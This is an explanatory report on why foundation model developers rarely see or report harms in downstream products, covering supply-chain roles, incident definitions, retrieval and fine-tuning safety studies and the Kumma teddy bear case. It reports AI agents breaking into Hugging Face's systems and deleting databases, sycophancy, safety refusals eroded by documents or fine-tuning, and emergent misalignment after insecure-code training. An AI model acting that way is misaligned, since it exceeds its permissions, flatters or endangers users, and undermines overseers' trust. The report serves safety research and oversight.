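# Why foundation model developers struggle to observe and report safety incidents in downstream applications

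## Who builds, changes and runs an AI application

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other organisations can build many different products on, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Many people use these models through the developer's own chat app, but the models also run in language courses, legal research tools and hospital software that carry other organisations' names. When one of those products harms a person, the company that trained the model may be separated from that person by several contracts. Regulators still expect that company to report. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must track and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. How much of the harm they can see depends first on who did what to the model before it reached the user.

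### The parties

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace who supplies what to whom. The search started with 36 model companies and covered more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs. It found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after names that rarely recur were removed. In the paper's terms, an organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. For the company that trained a model, downstream is everything that happens to the model after it leaves that company's own products. Because the search began with the big model companies, the map is densest around them and probably thinnest among small software firms and their customers.

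The model developer trains a foundation model and releases it. A cloud reseller, such as Amazon (through Bedrock) or Microsoft (through Azure), runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from a little over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025).

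A modifier changes the model itself after release, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The modifier doesn't need a copy of the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the customer provides specialist data and the model developer provides the model and the computers for the extra training; two firms have used their own legal data to adapt OpenAI models to legal work. Williams and colleagues use a wider category, "downstream developer", which also includes anyone who writes programs around a model to organise its work. The narrower category is more useful for tracing failures because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour, while a program around the model does not. Nobody seems to have a good count of modifiers. Hugging Face,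 a site where people share models, hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, and many looked like altered copies of older ones.

The application provider builds a product on a model and offers it under its own name. It writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the application gives the model before the user says anything), connects data and tools, and designs what people see. Duolingo did this with GPT-4 to build Duolingo Max. The provider sends text to the model and gets text back. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that the provider may have no insight into the model's inner workings. The model's developer may likewise not know the product built on it.

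A deployer is the organisation that puts the product to use, such as a hospital, bank or school. It decides which staff get the tool and who checks the output. The user is the person who interacts with the tool. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that users can often see little of what lies upstream. They may not know, for example, whose model they are talking to.

The last party is the affected person, who bears the consequences and may never have used the product. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of independent Turkish news outlets, which didn't operate Google's search system but lost 60 to 80% of their search traffic after Google changed its algorithms.

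One organisation can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and offers the app, so it is both the model developer and the application provider. For Duolingo Max, different companies hold those two roles. A hospital with its own programmers could fine-tune a model, build a tool on it and give the tool to its wards, which would make the hospital the modifier, application provider and deployer.

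The most confusing term is "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Both OpenAI and a ten-person firm that sells a product built on an OpenAI model are therefore providers. The Act also calls a firm that integrates a model into an AI system a "downstream provider", even if the model is its own. Fine-tuning rarely makes a firm the provider of a model, because the Commission's threshold is more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

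The meaning of "deployer" also varies. In the Act it means the organisation that uses a system under its own authority, but in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) it means the party that adapts the model for a particular purpose. Judging by the list of changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments in force since 27 July 2026 did not redefine "provider" or "deployer". Here "model developer" and "application provider" distinguish the two kinds of provider, and "deployer" has the Act's meaning.

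### Four routes to the user

The simplest route is the model developer's own app: someone opens ChatGPT and types, with no other company in between.

The developer's API (application programming interface) lets another firm's product send text to the model and receive its answers. The model runs on servers that the developer operates or rents.

An exchange through a cloud reseller looks identical to the user, but the model runs on the reseller's service. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Mistral Large, a French company's model that Microsoft hosts on Azure.

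With open weights, the developer publishes the model files, and anyone can download and run them on rented servers or their own computers.

The routes by which models reach users overlap, since cloud companies also host open-weight models. A single model can also have several routes, as Claude does through a website, an API and other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. The route largely determines what the model developer can observe afterwards, which may be nothing if the model runs on a private machine. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location. Of these, most of the forms had a standard field only for the model's name, so people who report problems are seldom asked about the route.

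### Incidents, near misses and plain errors

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, including mental health, or to property, communities or the environment. Disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as do violations of human rights and of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Use includes misuse and unintended uses. The word "indirectly" matters because in most downstream cases a person reads the output and acts on it before anyone is harmed.

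A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses separately from incidents, as AI hazards. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count any event that caused or could have caused harm as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), found the same split across the field. It notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm" events, while the EU's legal definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The choice changes any count of incidents, so totals that use different definitions are not directly comparable. In what follows, "incident" refers only to events that caused harm.

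Most model mistakes are not safety incidents. For example, a model may get a date wrong in a draft that nobody relies on. Longpre and colleagues use the broader term "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet, so a model can have a flaw for months without any incident.

### An invented case: the missing allergy

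Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward and what to watch for. A software firm built the assistant and sells it under its own name. The firm fine-tuned a large developer's foundation model on old discharge summaries, wrote a system prompt and connected the model to the hospital's records. One day the assistant drafts a summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, even though the allergy is in the patient's record.

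The firm is both modifier and application provider. The hospital is the deployer, the ward doctor who asks for the draft is the user, and the patient is the affected person. This division of labour is fairly ordinary, and *AI Supply Chains* (2025) uses nearly the same pair as an illustration, with one organisation that trains a language model and a healthcare app developer that fine-tunes it. The letter would look the same whether the firm got the model through the API, a cloud reseller or a download.

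How the event is classified depends on what happens next. If the ward doctor signs the letter, the family doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient has a reaction, it is an incident, even though two doctors acted between the model's output and the harm. If the pharmacist knows the patient and stops the prescription, it is a near miss. If the software firm finds the same omission in a test with a made-up patient, it has found an error, and perhaps a flaw worth fixing, but nobody could have been hurt. The model's output is identical in all three cases, so a model developer who saw only that output could not tell which had occurred.

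### Four steps to a report

Reporting, in the sense that NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives it, is a formal notification to a designated government body. (NIST is the US standards agency. It treats the continuous exchange of safety knowledge between companies, researchers and governments as something separate, information sharing.) Before the model developer can send such a notification about the missing allergy, four things have to happen:

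1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Word of it reaches the model developer.
3. Someone recognises the model's part in it.
4. The event meets a reporting rule.

Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. The family doctor sees a rash and may put it down to an allergy nobody knew about. Automatic monitoring has gaps even in the industry's own services. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure concerns faults in running services, so it can't be applied to hospitals, but it is hard to see why a ward would be better at noticing a missing line.

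If the hospital does notice, it will naturally complain to the software firm, whose name is on the product. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must tell the system's provider about a serious incident before it tells the authorities. This duty has been postponed and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. If the assistant counted as high-risk, the hospital would have to report to the software firm, which is the system's provider, and whether the model developer ever heard about the incident would depend on the firm.

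Even when the harm is obvious and everyone involved is a technical expert, it can take time to recognise the model's part in it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its own models had done it during an internal evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the episode to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so this was not a downstream case. In the hospital example, an investigator would have to separate the original model's part from that of the firm's fine-tuning, the system prompt, the connection to the records and the doctor who signed.

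Reporting laws often set high thresholds, and an allergic reaction that clears up with a tablet might well fall below them.

Since every step has to succeed, small losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 80% of the time when the one before it did. Then about 41 harms in 100 end in a developer's report (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). At 60%, about 13 in 100 do. The claim being tested is that downstream deployment weakens all four steps compared with a developer's own app. If that is right, a modest loss at each step would be enough to hide most of the harm.

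These steps can overlap or be skipped. A developer that reads its own logs might spot a dangerous answer directly, in which case noticing the problem, hearing about it and recognising the model's part happen at once. A journalist can publicise an incident within hours, without the news passing through three companies first. The hospital or the software firm could still report the incident itself, but the argument here concerns only what developers can report.

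If it is true, evidence for it will be hard to find. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream modification "surprisingly scarce" and suggest that the difficulty of proving a causal link may be the reason, but such harm may also be rare. Allmendinger and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. They matched 1,901 recorded incidents to companies that file with the US securities regulator, counting only the organisations that provided or deployed the system. When they also counted suppliers of components, such as the general-purpose model inside another firm's product, they added just 53 incidents. The underlying model may seldom contribute to harm, or the people who write up incidents may seldom find out which model was used. The sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the most widely used models could hardly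 have appeared in it.

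## How the setting of an application turns model behaviour into harm

The discharge summary that omitted the penicillin allergy could be an incident, a near miss or a test error, depending on who read it and what they did next. An application surrounds a model with instructions, documents, tools, checks and users. Any of these can make a harmless output dangerous, even if nobody has changed the model's weights since release. Changes to the weights are a separate source of failures.

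### What an application adds

In a training game for first-aiders, where the system prompt tells the model to play an emergency dispatcher, the sentence "The ambulance will be with you in ten minutes" is part of the exercise. In a health app whose system prompt asks only for a calm and reassuring tone, someone with chest pain might read the same sentence and wait for an ambulance that nobody has called.

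Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. If a hospital forgot to remove an outdated dosing guideline from 2015 from its store, a model that accurately repeats it could lead a nurse to give the wrong dose. The same answer would be correct for a medical historian.

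A model's output is only text until a person or a program acts on it. A command to delete a folder does nothing in a chat window, but it deletes the folder if the application can run commands and has permission to change live data. Coding agents have deleted whole databases this way. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that regulators should judge risk by autonomy, deployment context and tool use, because thresholds based on training compute cannot account for agents. They write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that about half of the downloads were for agents that operate in unconstrained environments.

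Human checking helps only if the checker can see the mistake. A ward doctor who reads a draft letter beside the patient's record may well notice that it omits an allergy, but one who sees only the draft has nothing to compare it with.

Whether an output is harmful also depends on the user. Instructions for lighting a match are useful to an adult on a camping trip but shouldn't be given to a four-year-old. Similarly, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) say in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that the dangerous information acceptable for a trained intelligence officer differs from what is acceptable for a layperson or a schoolchild, so evaluators have to assess each use separately.

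### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) generalise this kind of observation in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model without specifying the context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to lure them to a malicious page or attachment. The email itself may be ordinary, with an urgent deadline and a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, so marketing departments could not use it for theirs either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

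The argument is narrower than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on misuse and say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and other failures. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. They think it makes sense to study models when the concern is people relying too much on flawed medical or legal advice. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, objects to blanket statements in either direction, on the grounds that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or the place of use. The two essays take similar positions, and neither supports the idea that a developer can certify a model as safe for every product that someone might build on it.

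*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes evaluating AI systems in three layers, using misinformation as its example. Capability evaluation tests the technical system in isolation and can indicate, for instance, how likely it is to make false statements. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the system, which depends on who they are, what they want and where they are. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on institutions, the economy and society, some of which appear only at scale. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which summarises the framework, gives changes in trust in public media as an example of an effect that appears at scale.

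A model developer can run the capability tests before release without anyone's help. In the hospital case, such tests might measure how often the model omits a fact from a long record. Studying the human interaction would require someone to watch doctors at work and see whether they notice the omission. If hundreds of hospitals adopted the assistant and family doctors stopped trusting discharge letters, that would be a systemic effect, which no single hospital would be likely to detect.

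### The same models with and without people

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) measured the first two layers with the same models and medical problems, so its results show how far apart the layers can be. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them written scenarios from a set of ten, each describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use any source.

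On average, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People who used those models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The drop is about 60 percentage points for naming the condition but only about 12 for choosing the action, where the models were mediocre to begin with. How participants used the models therefore explains most of the missed diagnoses, but not every wrong decision about what to do. Participants left out symptoms the model needed, and they often failed to pick the right condition when a model suggested several. A developer who read such a conversation might find the correct condition in it and see nothing to report.

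This result seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that medical advice is a case for studying models, because testing the models alone would have given reassuring results. However, the study's participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully or, if frightened, less carefully. The three models are also old, all dating from 2024. A current model might ask better follow-up questions, which would narrow the gap even if its medical knowledge were the same.

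### When documents change a model's answers

Documents are easier to reproduce in a laboratory than users are. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a Bloomberg study, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without retrieval and then with it. For retrieval, a search program picked the five best-matching paragraphs for each question from the roughly 20 million in English Wikipedia, and the researchers told the model to answer only from those. Another AI model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

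Eight of the eleven models gave clearly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Only 5.3% of the sets retrieved from Wikipedia included a harmful answer to the question, so dangerous material in the source seems unlikely to explain most of the increase. The figures below, from An and colleagues, show the cases separately.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents |
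|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
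| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |

Llama-3-8B almost never gave unsafe answers without documents, but did so about one time in thirteen when given documents, even safe ones. An and colleagues read a sample of these unsafe answers and found two patterns. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In others, the model ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added dangerous material from its training. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to a task that looks like summarising sources.

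Gemma-7B appears to be an exception, but it looked safe partly because it was bad at the task. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions even when the documents contained the answer. Retrieval could also make attacks harder. The researchers used automated methods to find phrases that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions, and most of the phrases that worked on the model alone failed once they added documents. A developer's tests on the model alone could therefore understate or overstate the risk in an application that uses retrieval.

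All eleven models came out in 2023 or 2024 and are now old. A partial replication from September 2026 used somewhat newer ones (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-4-14B). Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested whether the problem came from dangerous content, from the topic or simply from longer input. They asked each model 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

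Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer. With on-topic documents that lacked it, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their usual rate or below, Phi-4 stayed slightly above its usual rate, and only Qwen was clearly worse. The models behaved most safely with random documents, which is evidence against longer input being the cause. In one case, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent, but when given related documents, it noted that they didn't contain the information and then listed the steps anyway.

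The Bloomberg finding that safe documents can make a safe model unsafe now looks like a weakness of particular models, and it may be less common than the 2025 results suggested. The more modest finding, that a bare model's safety score doesn't settle how it will behave with documents, has held up. Qwen was the third safest of the five models on its own and the least safe with relevant documents. Neither study covers today's leading commercial models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service, and both studies left out the filters that a real product would probably have. A model developer could run such retrieval tests itself, but not on a hospital's private records.

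### The Kumma bear

A November 2025 case involving Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, combined several of these factors. The toy used a commercial chatbot to hold conversations through a built-in microphone and speaker. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought it and three other AI toys for its annual safety report. One of the others, Robot MINI, couldn't stay online long enough to be tested.

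Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* on 13 November. Running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In short exchanges about sex or drugs, it tended to give a little information and then change the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it became sexually explicit, explaining sexual positions and, unprompted, bringing up role play between teachers and students.

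Owners could choose another model through a web page, and the researchers got the often-repeated instructions for lighting a match after switching the bear to Mistral Large. News coverage tended to merge these instructions with the responses from OpenAI's model. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), for example, mentioned advice on finding and igniting matches in its account of why OpenAI acted. OpenAI presumably had no record of the match-lighting conversation, since it took place with another company's model.

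The other toys show how much the product mattered. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, listed OpenAI among the companies that might receive a child's data and refused most questions about dangerous objects. Miko 3, a small robot, normally kept no memory from one question to the next, so a conversation could not build up to a forbidden topic. The comparison is loose because Murray and colleagues couldn't establish exactly which models those two toys used.

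Before publication, the researchers asked OpenAI about companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI, which did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, pointed to policies requiring its customers to keep minors safe. It also said that it offered tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported that on Friday 14 November, the day after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed it had cut off FoloToy's access. FoloToy, which had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, now suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit. OpenAI later told Fox Business that its rules covered every developer on its API and that it monitored and enforced them (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). Its monitoring may already have picked up something, but publicly the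 suspension came after a consumer group's test.

FoloToy resumed sales after about a week, saying it had strengthened its content moderation and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system. R.J. Cross, one of the PIRG researchers, told Futurism for *Bear Market* that a week seemed "on the short side". Accounts differ on which model the bear used next. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the choices on Kumma's web page, which suggested that OpenAI had restored access, while AFP found a statement on FoloToy's site that the toy now used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both could be true, since the toy offered a choice of models. PIRG tested the bear again in December and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, as Ars Technica reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.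 Because FoloToy had changed its safeguards and perhaps also the model, nobody outside the company can say which change fixed the problem.

The wider problem continued after the Kumma case. When PIRG tried to sign up for developer access at several model companies in 2026, only Anthropic asked substantive questions about the intended product, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked none, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its report that November, and two of them failed much as Kumma had. The GoLabs AI Panda and a toy rabbit from Alilo talked explicitly about sex and explained where to find dangerous objects in a home. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) adds that their filters, too, became less reliable as conversations went on. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to pull two of the tested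 toys, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

The Kumma case is not an incident in the sense used here, because adult researchers had the conversations and PIRG did not report any injured child. The researchers found a flaw, as a software firm might by testing with a made-up patient. It is not known whether children had similar conversations before November 2025, and a four-year-old who had one would be unlikely to complain.

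### Failures that turn up everywhere

Kumma's behaviour got worse over long conversations, which also supports an objection to focusing on an application's setting. In August 2025, three months before the bear made the news, OpenAI said that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The weakness was in the model and appeared in both ChatGPT and the teddy bear. If the most important failures are of this kind, the developer is the right party to look for them, and the details of each application are secondary.

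Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, is probably the best example. A sycophantic model accepts a pupil's wrong sum, praises a bad business plan and goes along with a doctor who wrongly says a patient has no allergies. Each application provider sees a few odd replies and may blame its own system prompt. A developer with access to conversations from many products could recognise the shared tendency and correct it for all of them.

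The Bloomberg results give this some support. An and colleagues found that the models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same with and without documents, and that many questions that led a model to answer unsafely on its own also did so with retrieval. They conclude that the model that is safest without retrieval will likely be the safest with it. A hospital would therefore have some reason to choose its model by the developer's safety tests.

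Even so, developers don't always spot such failures first. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days, after users complained. OpenAI later explained that its pre-release tests had looked good and that it had not been tracking sycophancy specifically. This happened in OpenAI's own app, where the company could observe the model's behaviour more closely than in applications run by others.

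The setting also affects how often a general weakness appears and how much harm it does. A toy without memory, for example, largely avoids the problem of long conversations. A model that agrees with a wrong sum loses a pupil a mark, while one that agrees with a mistaken claim about an allergy could put a patient in intensive care, even though the two replies might be equally short and polite. The objection is right that a developer is well placed to measure how often its model gives in to users and to report that as a flaw. But to report an incident, the developer would also need to learn what happened to the patient.

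## How fine-tuning and other changes create failures the developer never tested

A developer measures how readily its model gives in to users by testing the model it released. The hospital's assistant runs on a different version, because the software firm fine-tuned the model on old discharge summaries before selling the product. The firm wanted better letters, but the training may also have changed the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended.

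### What training on new examples does

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To fine-tune one, the modifier collects examples, each with an input and the answer the model should give, and a program adjusts the weights in small steps so that those answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

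−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ is the system prompt in example i, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the desired answer. The total depends only on how probable the desired answers are, and it falls as they become more probable. It doesn't measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, as the developer taught it to. Old discharge summaries contain no such requests, so if a training step happens to weaken the refusals, no example corrects it. Training also treats faults in the examples as part of the desired answers, so if the ward's old letters often left out allergies, the firm would be training its assistant to leave them out too.

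Qi and colleagues suggested that a model might forget its safety training. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that idea in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 altered models to compare with the originals. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the model as it processes a request to estimate whether the request is harmful. They then applied the probe unchanged to the altered versions.

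At the end of the user's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, even in one that went on to comply with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Slightly later, just before the answer began, harmful requests now looked more like harmless ones, and the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. The models still distinguished the two kinds of request, but this led to a refusal less often. However, a probe shows only what information a model holds, not whether the model uses it to decide how to answer.

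The content of the examples seems to matter more than training itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that a small Llama model was much less harmful when trained on its own answers to a set of ordinary questions than when trained on answers written by people. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a harmless fine-tune raised the measured rate of unsafe behaviour in Korean by 14.1 percentage points, while random changes of the same size had no detectable effect, so the size of the change doesn't explain the damage.

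### How much refusals weaken

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat from a downloaded copy. The training data were Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then sent each model 330 requests that OpenAI's or Meta's rules prohibited, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Training on Alpaca raised the share of answers with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly raised it somewhat less for both models.

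Those two models are long obsolete, but the effect also appears in newer ones. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 saved versions of a small Llama model and a Mistral model, again trained on Alpaca or Dolly, and found a substantial increase in harmfulness in every case. Cao and colleagues used newer models and more varied data, and their results are less uniform. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if its rate of compliance with harmful requests was at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's, which was true of 84 of the 138. The table covers the 120 models they made with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers to adjust their effect.

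| Original model | Harmful requests answered by the original | Fine-tunes with weakened refusals | Harmful requests answered by those | Harmful requests answered by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% |
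| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% | 0.7–11.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

Whether fine-tuning weakened refusals depended mostly on the kind of training data. In the first seven models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 fine-tunes, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, but the maths problems weakened them in OLMo-2-13B.

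*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that ordinary fine-tuning on the same medical questions damaged refusals in the same Llama model, which makes the earlier result less reassuring for medical products. The two teams presumably trained the model differently. Discharge summaries are also longer and less structured than exam questions, so it is hard to say which kind of data would have similar effects.

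### Models tuned for ordinary work

*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* examines a case closer to a real product, in which open chat models were fine-tuned on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support. On a test of harmful requests, the models' average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the training messages contained personal information. A travel company might never notice, because customers changing a hotel booking rarely ask for anything dangerous.

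In medicine, the most direct studies compare a specialised model with the general one it came from. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) did this by scoring models for safety in adversarial medical conversations in Japanese. Safety scores fell from 5.60 for Qwen3-8B to 4.50 for its medical derivative, and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger Qwen3-32B and its derivative.

Most of this research measures refusals, but the missing penicillin allergy didn't involve a request that should have been refused. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) is more relevant. It compared Qwen3-8B with a medically tuned version on measures that included demographic bias and the handling of safety-critical contradictions, and the tuned version did worse on all of them. An assistant that overlooks a contradiction between a prescription and a recorded allergy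 can hurt someone even when the doctor's request is proper.

Medical tuning can make some models safer and others less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical models consistently became safer, which suggests that careful training can prevent a loss of safety. The medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the models they were tuned from, and medical tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall.

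The broadest comparison, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, covers 100 models, including widely deployed ones for medicine and law. It found large changes in safety, both for better and for worse, and models often improved on some tests while getting worse on others. The tests themselves may explain part of these mixed results. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer harmful requests with incoherent text, which automatic judges rate unreliably. Changing the benchmark or judge can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning did any harm. There is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning changes safety behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how much a given medical or legal product will change.

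### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026; first released in February 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

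Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the answers. The altered models still refused most harmful requests, so a developer or modifier who tested only refusals could miss the problem.

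Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but one might do it by accident by using its own old software as training data. Other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and subtly harmful legal advice. Most of these datasets were at least partly machine-generated, and Betley and colleagues say it is not yet known how well the result holds for data that people wrote.

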